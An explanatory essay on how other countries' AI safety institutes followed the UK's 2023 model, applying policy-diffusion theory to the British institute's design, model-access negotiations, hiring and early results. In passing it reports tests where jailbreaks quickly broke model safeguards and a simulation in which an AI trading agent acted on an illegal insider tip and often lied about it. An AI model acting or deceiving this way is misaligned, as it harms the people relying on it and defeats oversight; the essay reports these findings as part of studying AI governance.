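# How national AI safety institutes copied the British model

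## What an AI safety institute is, and how to tell imitation from learning

An AI safety institute is a government or government-backed technical body that studies and tests advanced artificial intelligence for serious risks, usually without power to regulate the companies that build it. The United Kingdom founded the first in November 2023. Within about a year, the United States, Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea had similar bodies, and an international network linked them. The British body became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June, but "AI safety institute" remains a convenient label for all of them.

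These similar institutes could have come about in at least three ways. Ministers may have copied a prestigious example without knowing whether it worked. They may have seen what worked at the British institute and adopted it. Or they may have faced the same problem at the same time and reached similar answers on their own. Telling these apart requires some terms from AI testing and some from the study of how policies spread between countries.

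### What the institutes test, and why governments wanted their own testers

The institutes focus mainly on "frontier models". *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) takes its definition of the term from the declaration that governments signed in November 2023 at the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England. Frontier models are highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. "General-purpose" separates a system like the one behind ChatGPT, which can draft a contract or debug a program, from software for a single job such as reading X-rays. Because the frontier moves, a model that was there in 2023 is far behind in 2026, so a body that tests frontier models never finishes, and its tests soon become outdated. The signatories worried about deliberate misuse and about losing control of systems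 whose capabilities nobody fully understands, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Testers choose a risk, write tasks to test for it, run the model on them and score the answers. Araujo and colleagues list four questions that the early British evaluations covered: whether a model could help someone mount a cyberattack, whether it could provide expert knowledge of chemistry and biology that has harmful uses, whether it could act on its own in ways people would struggle to control, and whether users could get past its safeguards ("jailbreak" it).

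A model's test score is harder to interpret than an exam mark, because the model may fail a task either through lack of ability or because the testers prompted it badly or gave it the wrong tools. *AI Safety Institutes* (Variengien and Martinet, 2024) points out that nobody can reliably predict how a model will respond to unfamiliar inputs or find the upper limit of its capabilities, and that connecting a model to other tools can extend what it does. A bad score is therefore only weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, although a good score does establish that it has one.

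Pre-deployment testing is evaluation by an outside body before the developer releases the model, when the findings can still change the product or delay the launch. In 2024, the AI company Anthropic let the British institute test its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and the American institute received the results too. Such testing usually depends on the developer granting access voluntarily. A tester with "black-box" access sends questions and reads answers, as a customer would, while one with "white-box" access can look at the model's internal workings. Testers may also see the model before or after the tuning that shapes how it responds to users. Variengien and Martinet expect these differences to affect how well evaluations work. Two institutes could therefore both truthfully report pre-deployment testing but have done quite different kinds of evaluation.

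*The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024) traces governments' interest in doing this work themselves to the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, which pushed policymakers to take up the risks of AI. According to the paper, until the Bletchley summit a year later, companies normally briefed officials on what their models might do. An official who relies on these briefings learns only what the developer has looked for and chosen to pass on. At Bletchley, the participating companies committed to independent testing.

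It was still undecided who would do the testing. Developers ran their own safety tests, but without a common standard of quality, and some tests involve national security secrets that only cleared government bodies may handle. Variengien and Martinet cite both as reasons for public institutes. A few nonprofit groups had begun to build the field in late 2022 and early 2023. Araujo and colleagues doubt that these groups could have kept pace with industry on their own, and think that a state body can negotiate access more easily because a company that refuses a government may later face a stricter law.

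Officials in Tokyo or Ottawa could have reasoned the same way without hearing of London's plans, so independent response is a plausible explanation. But this reasoning only explains why governments wanted competent public testers. Those testers could have worked in a regulator, in an intelligence agency, under a university contract or in a single laboratory jointly funded by several countries. The choice of a separate, non-regulatory institute needs a further explanation.

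### The institutional model

The fullest early description of the model comes from Araujo and colleagues, who wrote in October 2024 about the British, American and Japanese institutes, which they call the first wave. They found that all three are technical bodies inside government, with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI systems and no regulatory powers.

They also share three functions. Research is mostly empirical work on how to test models and make them safer. Standards work turns that knowledge into guidelines and protocols that companies and other governments might follow. Cooperation means acting as a go-between for governments, industry and researchers, at home and abroad. Evaluations are central to all three functions, as the main subject of the research, the basis for standards, and a source of shared terms for agreements between institutes.

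By the same description, the institutes do not take charge of everything a government does about AI, a job that Araujo and colleagues think would better suit a ministry or a group of agencies. They are also not large bureaucracies or regulators. In this account, not regulating protects their technical focus and keeps them out of political fights. Critics of the model complain that it neglects matters such as bias or national competitiveness, that it duplicates existing standards bodies, or that the institutes are too close to the companies they test.

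A body that cannot compel anyone is easy to create because it may need no new law and threatens no company. It is therefore a sensible first experiment for a government that is unsure what to do, but also an easy gesture for one that wants to be seen doing something. Adopting the model does not by itself show which motive a government had.

Araujo and colleagues also drew their definition from three bodies they had grouped together because they were alike, so the fact that those three fit it is not evidence of how far the model spread. They counted seven jurisdictions with institutes of roughly this kind at the time, including some whose bodies had other names or, in the European Union's case, regulatory powers. They included bodies with other names because other analysts grouped them together for their similar purposes and histories, governments sometimes described them as safety institutes,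 and they filled that role at international meetings. A body could meet the last two criteria while testing very little.

Araujo and colleagues call the model one of the first, perhaps the first, in AI governance that different governments have adopted in a similar form. They say that why it emerged is outside their scope, but they remark that the British process leading up to Bletchley heavily influenced all three first-wave institutes. Mohanty and Bharadwaj report that people had begun to speak of a "Bletchley effect". If Araujo and colleagues are right about the influence, that counts against fully independent invention. But influence alone doesn't distinguish learning from imitation, because a government can be influenced by an example it has studied closely or by one it has merely admired.

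### How organisations and policies come to resemble one another

*The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) gives a long-standing sociological account of the second kind of influence. It starts from the paradox that rational people make their organisations more and more alike as they try to change them. The paper calls this process isomorphism and identifies three pressures that cause it.

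Coercive pressure comes from those an organisation depends on, such as a funder or legislature that insists on certain organisational forms. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty. When people do not know which methods work, or cannot agree on their goals, they model their organisation on one that looks legitimate or successful. Normative pressure comes from the professions. People who have the same training, read the same papers and move between the same employers tend to build the same kind of organisation wherever they work.

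In 2023, conditions in AI safety strongly favored mimetic pressure, because there was no agreed method for showing that a model was safe. Some of the conditions for normative pressure were also present, because there were few specialists. These conditions don't prove that governments were imitating rather than learning, since uncertainty also gives a government good reason to look for evidence.

An institution can also copy a form without doing the work the form is meant for, which is called decoupling. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations adopt formal structures partly as "myth and ceremony", to gain acceptance from the world around them, and then let their actual work diverge from those structures. Strang and Chang found, for example, that many countries ratified international labour treaties guaranteeing welfare rights, but welfare spending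 rose afterwards only in developed countries. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), who recount the finding in their *Introduction* to a set of studies on the spread of liberal policies, add that the other signatories need not have acted in bad faith. A strong international norm can lead governments to sign even when they lack the means to comply.

Political scientists study the same subject in policymaking and call it "diffusion". Simmons and colleagues say diffusion happens when other countries' earlier choices systematically influence a government's own. Diffusion is therefore a process, and Gilardi (2012), in *Transnational diffusion*, warns against confusing it with convergence, a possible outcome. Policies may diffuse and still end up different in each country, or become similar without diffusion. Dobbin, Simmons and Garrett (2007), in *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies*, sort theories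 of how diffusion works into four mechanisms.

Coercion occurs when a strong state or an international organisation uses its power to get another country to adopt a policy. The usual examples are the reforms that the International Monetary Fund requires of borrowers and the European Union requires of countries that want to join. Coercion can also be milder, as when a powerful country moves first and the others find it easiest to coordinate on its choice. Simmons and colleagues argue that to show coercion, a researcher must identify who applied the pressure, establish that they wanted this policy, and find the channel they used.

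Competition means that a government changes policy because a rival has done so and might otherwise take its investment or export markets. By Gilardi's account, a country that sells coffee to Europe is more likely to sign a treaty protecting foreign investors once other sellers of coffee to Europe have signed, while treaties signed by sellers of steel to North America make no difference. For AI institutes, competition would mean something like a government founding one so that AI companies don't choose to set up in a neighbouring country instead.

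Learning is a change of belief in response to evidence. In its strict form it follows Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability. Let a government start with some odds that testing institutes work. When evidence arrives from abroad, the new odds are

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if institutes work) / P(evidence if they do not).

Suppose officials begin at even odds and then see British results that would be three times as likely if such institutes worked. The odds move to three to one, or 75%. If there are no results to see, the final fraction is one and the odds stay put. A government may still found an institute at that point, because the risk seems urgent and the cost is small, but it has not learned from British results. (The sight of other governments adopting can itself count as evidence that they know something, an idea that economists model as an informational cascade.)

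Officials rarely calculate like this. Gilardi describes two shortcuts they take instead, which are giving too much weight to vivid cases and generalising too readily from a few. For example, after Chile's bold privatisation of pensions in 1981, national savings rose dramatically and several Latin American governments adopted similar schemes. Most of the rise in savings later turned out to have other causes, and private pensions were much harder to run than expected. This was learning of a sort, because those governments had looked at evidence, but it came from one striking country over a short period.

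A government emulates when it adopts a policy because the policy has come to seem appropriate, largely regardless of its effects. It may follow a prestigious country, experts who advocate the policy, or governments it regards as peers. Emulation is close to what DiMaggio and Powell call mimetic and normative pressure, and their third pressure, coercion, appears in both lists. None of the three corresponds to learning from measured results.

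Simmons and colleagues concede that the border between learning and emulation is blurred, because the more limited the learning, the more it resembles taking cues from familiar countries. One of the studies they introduce is a borderline case. Lee and Strang looked at rich countries that cut public-sector jobs in the 1980s and 1990s, and found that governments acted on evidence that cuts had helped the economy elsewhere but heavily discounted evidence that larger public sectors were good for growth. Governments gave weight to the results that fit an already accepted theory.

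Scholars also disagree about how much governments learn from one another. Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons, summing up a later book of such studies, conclude that textbook learning demands more information and inference than governments can manage, and they find strong support for competition and emulation. Gilardi sees more evidence of learning, citing several studies in which governments were more likely to adopt a policy that had gone well elsewhere. These policies included investment treaties that had coincided with more foreign investment and health-care reforms that had coincided with lower spending. Much of the disagreement is probably about how strictly to define learning. But Gilardi's cases may be a poor guide to AI safety institutes, because finance ministries publish spending and investment figures every year, and nothing comparable exists for the safety of AI models.

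### Two meanings of "convergent learning"

The claim that governments converged by learning, rather than merely copying Britain, can mean two things. Governments may have learned from British results, in which case the British institute is part of the cause, and they would have done something else if it had not existed or had produced worse results. Or each government may have learned about AI, seen the same danger and designed a similar body for itself. In that case the British institute is just the first of several, and the others would look much the same if it had never existed.

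The second meaning is independent response. *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence* (Holzinger and Knill, 2005) lists five mechanisms that make national policies alike: imposition, harmonisation, regulatory competition, communication between countries, and "independent problem-solving". Diffusion researchers treat the last of these as the null hypothesis, which they must reject before claiming that one country influenced another.

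The worry that similar cases may be copies is much older than the study of policy. In 1889 the statistician Francis Galton objected to a paper comparing marriage customs across societies, suggesting that some of the tribes might have taken their customs from a common source and so were not separate cases. This is known as "Galton's problem". The opposite error is also possible, because customs that look like copies may be separate solutions to the same difficulty.

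A common shock makes this harder to sort out. ChatGPT reached every government at about the same time, so we would expect a cluster of new institutes soon afterwards even if no government had influenced another. Political economists had a similar argument about why national economies opened in the late twentieth century. One school credited falling transport and communication costs, which affected everyone. Garrett and Lange replied that countries had opened at very different speeds and to different degrees, which a common cause could not explain by itself. The equivalent for AI institutes is to examine the details of each body, not just the cluster.

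Statistics will help little in telling imitation from learning here, because there are only a handful of institutes with a few years of history. The usual statistical method compares many countries over many years and measures whether policy in one follows policy in those connected to it; one of the best-known studies used 182 countries. The alternative is what Gilardi calls process tracing, in which a researcher assembles documents, dates and decisions until they support one account over another. Five features of the record seem most likely to help.

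| Feature | If governments imitated | If they learned from British results | If they responded independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Adoption before there were results to see | Adoption after results, and because of them | Adoption in step with the problem or with local events |
| Selection | The whole design, incidental details included | The parts that had worked | Overlap only where the problem demands it |
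| Local fit | Often poor | Good, after adaptation | Good from the start |
| Form and practice | A lasting gap is likely | A close match | A close match |
| Revision | Little, or only when the original changes | Changes that follow results at home and abroad | Changes that follow local needs and results |

### Reading the five tests

The simplest test is timing. Simmons and colleagues propose that when governments learn from one another, measurable success in one country should raise the chance of adoption elsewhere. A government that committed to an institute before Britain had any results cannot have learned from those results. But early adoption does not show that the government imitated Britain, because a government responding on its own would also move early.

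An institute's results are hard to identify because nobody can observe a catastrophe it helped prevent. The evidence has to be more immediate, such as access that companies actually granted, published evaluations, or a weakness that a developer fixed after testers found it. Officials may also have exchanged findings in private. Governments learn about politics as well as policy. In a study of cuts to unemployment benefits, Gilardi found that right-wing governments were more sensitive to the electoral consequences of other countries' reforms, while left-wing governments were more sensitive to the practical effects. A minister in early 2024 could already have learned that founding an AI institute brought good publicity and little opposition, without learning whether the institute made anyone safer.

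The best evidence of copying is often a trivial detail. Venezuela once drew up a blacklist of tax havens by copying Mexico's legislation, including a reference to the Mexican constitution. Because Mexico's list included Venezuela, Venezuela blacklisted itself. Two governments responding independently to the same problem could not have arrived at that text. For AI institutes, similar evidence would be names, lists of tasks or organisational quirks that recur in several countries without any practical need for them.

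A government may take only some parts of a design because it judged the rest ineffective, because it could not afford the rest, or because only a loose idea reached it. Selective borrowing should therefore count as learning only if there is some sign that officials compared the parts and had evidence for their choice. The political scientist Kurt Weyland, whose work Gilardi discusses, separates a "principle", a general direction that leaves room for many designs, from a "model", one worked-out way of organising things. Governments tend to adopt models with few changes, while principles produce more varied results. "Governments should test frontier models" is a principle, while "A small technical institute without regulatory powers should test frontier models before release" is much closer to a model.

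How well an institute fits its country depends on which AI developers are based there, which specialists the state can afford to hire, which companies will give it access to their models, and which existing agencies already do part of the job. A country with no frontier developer and little leverage over foreign ones might still need expertise in AI risk, but it would have less obvious use for a laboratory built around testing models before release. A government that learns from another country's institute should adapt the design, because a careful learner discounts evidence from countries unlike its own. A government that designs its institute independently should also arrive at a good fit, so good fit is evidence against imitation but doesn't distinguish learning from independent design. Even as evidence against imitation, it is weaker than it first appears, because a government that copied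 an institute for prestige may then house it in whatever agency had room, and the result can look like thoughtful adaptation.

The obvious way to check whether an institute's practice matches its form is to compare its announced functions with what it has done. If its mandate includes evaluating advanced AI models, the comparison should cover whether it has evaluated any, what access it had, and whether anybody acted on the findings. A lasting gap is the sign of decoupling, but a gap in the first year means little because new bodies need time to recruit. Some evaluations are also secret, which can make the gap look larger than it is. An institute that depends on voluntary access may have capable staff and nothing to test because a company refused. That would be a failure of the institutional model and might have nothing to do with the government's motives for adopting it. A close match does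 not rule out imitation either, since a government can copy a design for its prestige and then run it well.

Revision takes longest to observe and is probably the best single guide to learning. If governments care about results, they should change a design when the results disappoint and expand it when they don't. A government that is imitating has less reason to change anything until the original it admires changes, and then it should follow whether or not it had the same problem. Gilardi reports a version of this test from work with Füglister and Luyet on health-care reforms. They reasoned that if the reforms were spreading as a norm, evidence about results should have mattered early and faded as the reforms became standard. Instead, they found that learning became more important over time.

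The motive for a change matters as much as the change itself. A new government may rename an institute or rewrite its mandate for ideological reasons, and on paper this looks the same as a response to evidence. A revision would count as learning if officials tied it to specific findings, their own or someone else's, and it addressed the shortcoming those findings exposed. Such a revision would be weak evidence of why the country founded its institute, since a government can begin by copying and start considering results only once it has its own institute.

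## The British original, 2023 to early 2024

The British institute grew out of a taskforce with a broader purpose. Rishi Sunak's government announced the Foundation Model Taskforce in March 2023, naming it after the large, adaptable AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT, and gave it an initial £100 million on 24 April. That day's press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, put national capability first. Ministers wanted Britain to have "sovereign" capabilities in the technology, and businesses and public services to adopt it widely. They planned to spend the money on infrastructure and public procurement, with pilots in public services within six months. They also wanted Britain to lead on AI safety, partly because they thought the public would not accept systems it could not trust, but the announcement did not mention testing companies' models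 before release.

Ministers modelled the taskforce on the one that had secured Britain's COVID-19 vaccines. Like that body, it would have an expert chair and report directly to the Prime Minister. The vaccine taskforce had visibly succeeded, but its task was to obtain a product that could be counted. Its success was therefore weak evidence that the same form would suit the study of AI risks, where nobody had agreed what success would look like.

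The emphasis moved to safety within weeks. In May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street and, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), surprised them by turning the conversation to risk. On 12 June, in his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023), Sunak described the same £100 million as more than any other government was spending on AI safety. That month he appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur, as chair of the taskforce. On 7 September the government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. In a ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2023), the government linked the new name to the taskforce's role in evaluating models.

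Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October and launched it on 2 November, the second day of the Bletchley Park summit. *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), a letter from the technology secretary to a House of Lords committee, presented the institute as a more permanent structure for the taskforce. But the taskforce's work on finding public-sector uses for AI and strengthening British capabilities stayed in the ministry, according to *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023). Other governments at Bletchley therefore saw only the safety part of what had begun as an industrial project.

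### The design choices

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology set out the institute's design in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), published at the launch. The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Its three functions were evaluating advanced systems, doing foundational safety research, and passing information between governments, companies, researchers and the public. The department expected the institute to support standardisation but did not make this a separate function.

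The institute was a unit inside the department, as the taskforce had been. According to the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), the department's most senior civil servant answered for the taskforce's spending, the Treasury applied its usual controls, ministers answered to Parliament, and appointees followed the normal rules on conflicts of interest. Hogarth reported jointly to the Prime Minister and the technology secretary. Ministers could create such a unit in months because it needed no act of Parliament. They could change it as easily, and a later government did so when it renamed the institute.

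The founding paper states that the institute "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation". This followed from the Sunak government's policy at the time. The government had published a white paper on AI regulation but had not legislated, and in the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) Hogarth repeated its view that premature or excessively broad rules could damage innovation. The government does not appear to have compared testers with and without legal powers. A country with different plans for regulation would have had less reason to set up an institute without powers, so finding one there is evidence of imitation. The evidence is not conclusive, because such a body is easy to create and a country might choose it for that reason alone.

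The first mandate was limited to advanced AI, but the department defined this broadly. It included narrow systems that could do great harm, and openly released models as well as those behind access controls. The department also planned to study societal impacts such as biased outputs, psychological harm and effects on democracy, alongside misuse, weak safeguards and loss of control. The mandate therefore covered some of the harms that critics later said the British model left out.

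Testing came first among the institute's functions because only a handful of private organisations could evaluate the most advanced models, and most of that work took place inside the companies that built them, where outsiders could not verify the results. The department said that the institute's own tests would not be pass/fail examinations, and that the institute would not certify any system as safe or be responsible for release decisions.

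The government promised to fund the institute each year until the end of the decade at the taskforce's 2024–25 level, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money. This was an unusually long commitment to an untried body. Hogarth later said that ministers had doubled down on a bet by founding the institute, and on its first anniversary the AI Safety Institute acknowledged that there had been "no playbook" for such a body. Britain designed it without experience of testing frontier models, which no government then had.

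### What the developers promised

Voluntary access began with Sunak's announcement, in a June speech, that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had "committed to give early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". "Early" could mean months or days before release, and "priority" access need not come before release at all. A week later, The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that it was still unclear what the companies would share.

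By TIME's account, Downing Street officials had agreed the wording with the companies but not the technical details. They did not know whether they would receive the models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a model and allow much deeper inspection than a conversation with it. They also did not know whether they could run the models on secure government computers or would have to use the companies' own machines. Secure computers would matter when testing for knowledge of nuclear or biological weapons.

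The government asked for the weights, and the companies refused. Weights are their most valuable property, and giving them to one government would invite requests from others. Officials then concluded that they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface, dropped the request and privately conceded that it had been a mistake. They still worried that a company watching the tests could adjust its model to pass them. As a compromise, the companies agreed not to keep logs of the institute's tests on their servers or require individual testers to identify themselves. TIME reports that officials learned from these negotiations where power lay, and decided that keeping the companies cooperative mattered more than pressing them.

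In September 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce reported that the companies had committed to "deep model access". On 30 October it wrote in its second progress report that it was still working with them to secure that access (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). Three days later, on the institute's first day, the government wrote in the founding paper that companies had pledged access to the taskforce and that it would "seek" the same for the institute.

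### What the Bletchley statement committed anyone to

The summit's main text on testing is the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a short chair's statement. It covers a session on 2 November attended by leaders from ten countries and the European Union, and by executives from companies including Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. China had signed the broader Bletchley Declaration the day before, but Rappler reported that it did not attend this session or endorse the testing agreement.

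The participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models. They acknowledged that external tests should take place before and after deployment, and governments planned to invest in their own testing capacity. But the statement contained no penalty for refusing, and it did not specify which models a company must submit, how long before release, what kind of access testers would get, or what would happen if a test found something alarming.

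The statement also divided responsibility by where a developer was based. Governments accepted a growing role in making sure that outsiders evaluated models "developed within their countries", in line with local law. Most of the companies at the meeting were American. Britain had Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company, so the British institute depended on goodwill to evaluate most frontier models. A government with no frontier developer had even less leverage, although the statement preserved its right to protect its citizens from models deployed in its country.

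Other accounts described the commitment more firmly than the published statement did. In a UK government press release issued the same day, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, Sunak called it a "historic agreement" to test models before and after release. Axios used the stronger reading in its headline, *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023). By February 2024, Hogarth had written in *AI Safety Institute* (2024), the body's third progress report, that companies agreed at Bletchley that governments should test their models before release. Mohanty and Bharadwaj's description of a commitment to independent testing is similarly firm. The companies may have given firmer assurances in private.

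In the statement, the ten other participants endorsed the principle of public testing capacity, and Britain offered, through its institute, to help other countries develop their own. The taskforce and summit teams had already held senior meetings with more than 30 countries. The UK government's launch announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, named partnerships with Singapore and with an American institute announced that same week, and included messages of support from Japan and Canada. Germany's message was cooler, expressing interest and a wish to explore cooperation. Because Britain was promoting its model, the governments that attended are less likely to have developed theirs entirely independently. This promotion was far from coercive, since Britain attached no penalty to declining its help.

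### Access in practice, and the use of a finding

In March 2024, UK ministers announced in *Spring Budget puts UK on fast-track to becoming science and technology superpower* (2024) that the institute had evaluated frontier models both before and after release, a first for any government. They named no model and gave no findings. Hogarth's progress report in May referred to pre-deployment tests on "a frontier model", in the singular. Three people with knowledge of the matter later told TIME that the institute had tested Google's Gemini Ultra before its launch, and two of them said the test had found no significant new risks. Ministers may have been referring to this model.

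*Safety first?*, published on 17 May 2024 by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies AI and society, was much less favourable. It cited reports that three of the four major developers had failed to give the AI Safety Institute the pre-release access it had requested to their latest models. Where companies did give access, testers could usually only send prompts through a programming interface and could not examine the training data. A few days later, Hogarth wrote that leading companies were showing "real engagement" with pre-deployment testing.

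The two accounts can both be true, since a company may negotiate seriously for months without handing over a model. In the spring of 2024, a foreign official looking at the British record would have found at least one pre-release test and no sign that such tests were routine. Access later improved, and TIME counted at least three frontier models tested before launch by January 2025.

If a test found a problem, the institute could tell the developer, inform ministers or other governments, or publish the finding. It could not delay a release or require a fix. In its paper on evaluation methods, the AI Safety Institute (2024) called itself a "secondary check" and said its feedback to companies came with no warranty of accuracy. It kept the details of its methods secret so that developers could not prepare for the tests, and planned to publish only selected results, leaving out proprietary or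 security-sensitive information.

The Ada Lovelace Institute thought this arrangement inadequate. It compared the arrangement to a medicines regime in which drug companies set the standards and the regulator cannot refuse approval, and called for legal powers to compel access and block releases. It also pointed out that a developer could submit one version of a model and release another that behaved differently, since even small changes can override safety features. A power to block releases would not solve that problem by itself, because the tester would still need to know that it had the version being released.

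The main arguments for the voluntary approach are speed and cooperation. A law would have taken far longer than the few months the taskforce needed to get its first access to models, and companies might have resisted a body that could stop their products. This defence holds only if companies choose to act on what testers tell them. In its progress reports and evaluation paper up to May 2024, the institute gave no example of a developer changing a model after a British test. Security and commercial secrecy may explain the omission, but they also kept other governments from knowing whether the approach was making models safer.

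### Hiring a research team inside a ministry

The taskforce called itself "a start-up inside government". When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, his department had about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join in April. Hogarth measured the taskforce's progress by its team's combined years of experience in frontier AI.

| Date | Technical researchers | Combined experience | Partner organisations |
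|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | 3 years | None reported |
| 7 September 2023 | Not stated | Over 50 years | First partnerships announced |
| 30 October 2023 | Not stated | 150 years | 11 |
| 5 February 2024 | 23 | 168 years | Over 20 |
| May 2024 | Over 30 | Not stated | Not stated |

The team's total years of experience show that the government could attract specialists, which many people had doubted. In September Hogarth quoted Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who had said in May that nobody in government could get AI right. But the total doesn't measure what the team produced. A team could double it by hiring distinguished people, even if they then tested nothing. It also doesn't measure how much time each person gave to the work.

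Early hires came from universities, nonprofits and AI companies. Yarin Gal joined as research director and kept a post at Oxford, while David Krueger of Cambridge helped plan the research programme. In October the taskforce announced Jade Leung, who had led work on the governance of advanced AI at OpenAI, and Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in social harms. Geoffrey Irving, who had led a safety team at Google DeepMind, and Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, joined as research directors in February 2024. By then Krueger was returning to academic work and Chowdhury had agreed to collaborate in other ways. The researchers' combined experience grew by a net 18 years from November to January, compared with 100 in the seven weeks before the summit. Hogarth hoped to have 50 to 60 technical researchers by the end of 2024.

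The taskforce paired these outsiders with people who knew how government worked. Its director, Ollie Ilott, came from the Prime Minister's private office and had earlier run the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team. The advisory board included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, the head of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, a deputy national security adviser and a leading doctor. The vice-chair, Matt Clifford, was also Sunak's representative for the summit. These appointments gave the new taskforce scientific credibility and access to secret expertise, and tied it closely to the Prime Minister's diplomatic project.

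The taskforce also relied on partners for much of its early technical work. ARC Evals, a nonprofit later renamed METR, had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic. Trail of Bits supplied cybersecurity expertise, and Apollo Research studied whether models might deceive their users. Two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, another nonprofit, came on secondment to help design tests of models' social effects. A country without access to similar specialists would have found this part of the British approach hard to copy.

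Pay was a serious obstacle to recruitment. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," Hogarth wrote in October. Jade Leung took a large pay cut to leave OpenAI, according to Perrigo's *Jade Leung* (2024). The institute did have some room to depart from normal civil service pay. A later advert placed a senior technical post outside the government's pay framework for digital staff. Another, *Technical Programme Manager, AISI*, published after the institute was renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, offered £85,000 to £135,000. Neither advert shows what the first recruits earned in 2023.

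Hiring rules were the other obstacle. British civil servants are normally hired on merit after a fair and open competition, and an independent regulator, the Civil Service Commission, enforces this. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) says the institute approached the regulator in 2024 with an unusual difficulty, because the people it wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying.

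The law allows the Civil Service Commission to exempt appointments from open competition when the needs of the civil service justify it. The Commission recognises ten kinds of exception, including temporary appointments, secondments and highly specialist skills. It piloted "Class Approvals" for the institute, which let the institute hire a small number of people within agreed limits on role type and selection method. Candidates still had to pass several technical and behavioural interviews. The institute reported regularly on its use of the approvals, and the Commission raised the institute's allowance as confidence grew. The Commission has since extended the approach to other organisations.

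The jobs were correspondingly short. In an advert circulating by April 2024, the AI Safety Institute described the contract as "Temporary (not fair and open)" and offered 12 to 24 months, with a loan or secondment as alternatives. The practice continued, and the Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists a head of testing appointed for 24 months under the exception for temporary appointments. Short contracts help attract researchers who do not want a civil service career, but the institute must keep replacing them, and some will return to the companies whose models they tested.

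Very little of this appears in the founding paper, which promises an interdisciplinary team but does not mention exemptions from the recruitment rules. The Commission published its account more than two years after the launch. Unless British officials explained the arrangements privately, a government working from the founding paper could copy the institute's functions and still lack the means to staff them, which could lead to decoupling.

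### What other governments could see, and when

The British results reached the public in stages, so the timing test needs exact dates.

| Date | What Britain had made public | What it had not |
|---|---|---|
| 2 November 2023 | The institute's design, the testing statement, and figures for staff and partners | Published results from the institute's own evaluations |
| 5–9 February 2024 | News that pre-deployment testing had begun, and summaries of research done for the summit | Which models it was testing before release, and what it had found |
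| 6–7 March 2024 | News that it had evaluated models before and after release | The names of the models and the findings |
| 20 May 2024 | Results from tests of models already on the market | Results from any pre-release test |

Besides the documents, the taskforce showed delegates at Bletchley ten-minute demonstrations on the first day, covering misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. Outside partners contributed some of the work. When the institute published summaries on 9 February, it wrote that the demonstrations were meant to show a broad audience what current systems could do and what might come next, not "to present robust evaluations research".

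The evidence in the summaries varied in strength. The institute's own researchers gave a series of models 101 microbiology questions and found a clear trend on this narrow test, with accuracy rising from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. In work with Trail of Bits, cybersecurity experts judged that models might help novices with a limited number of tasks in a cyberattack, but nobody compared novices with and without a model. With the company Faculty, the institute found that basic prompting could break a model's safeguards immediately, and that more sophisticated methods took only a couple of hours.

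In a test of bias in career advice, a model recommended that a teenager interested in French and history become a diplomat 93% of the time when told the parents were affluent. When told they were less affluent, it recommended this 13% of the time and usually suggested becoming a historian instead. In a simulation by Apollo Research, an AI trading agent under pressure acted on an illegal insider tip 70% of the time and often lied about it afterwards. The institute cautioned that this was a single example and did not show how often such behaviour would occur in real use.

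These findings gave governments reason to take AI risks more seriously and to believe that careful testing could reveal them. They were much weaker evidence for the British institutional model, because universities, companies and nonprofits could have done most of this work, and partners did a good deal of it. The distinctive claim for a state institute was that it could get access to a model before release, find what the developer had missed and prompt a change. The only relevant information published by February was the news that testing had begun.

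The AI Safety Institute published its first technical results, *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024), on 20 May 2024, just before the next summit, in Seoul. In April it had tested models that were already public, covering cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, autonomous action and safeguards. It found that the models could supply some knowledge with harmful uses but struggled in other areas, and that even basic jailbreaks defeated their safeguards. The institute released its testing software, Inspect, at about the same time. Other governments could now examine British methods to some extent and judge the team's competence, but they still could not see what Britain had gained from testing models early.

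By November 2023, anyone could already see that the British government had hired respected researchers, that the leading AI companies would publicly welcome a testing body with no formal powers, and that the launch had drawn praise from abroad. This was good evidence that such a body was politically feasible.

Governments could have learned more from private briefings, especially if they had agreed partnerships with the institute. But at the time of the summit, those briefings are unlikely to have included pre-release results. In the launch documents, ministers gave the institute the first task of building its evaluation process in time for the models expected in 2024, and in January 2024 it was still advertising on WiredGov for people to build and lead its teams on loss of control and safeguards. Governments that committed themselves at Bletchley had almost certainly seen no results from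 the institute's central task, although any that decided in the spring could have heard about some in confidence.

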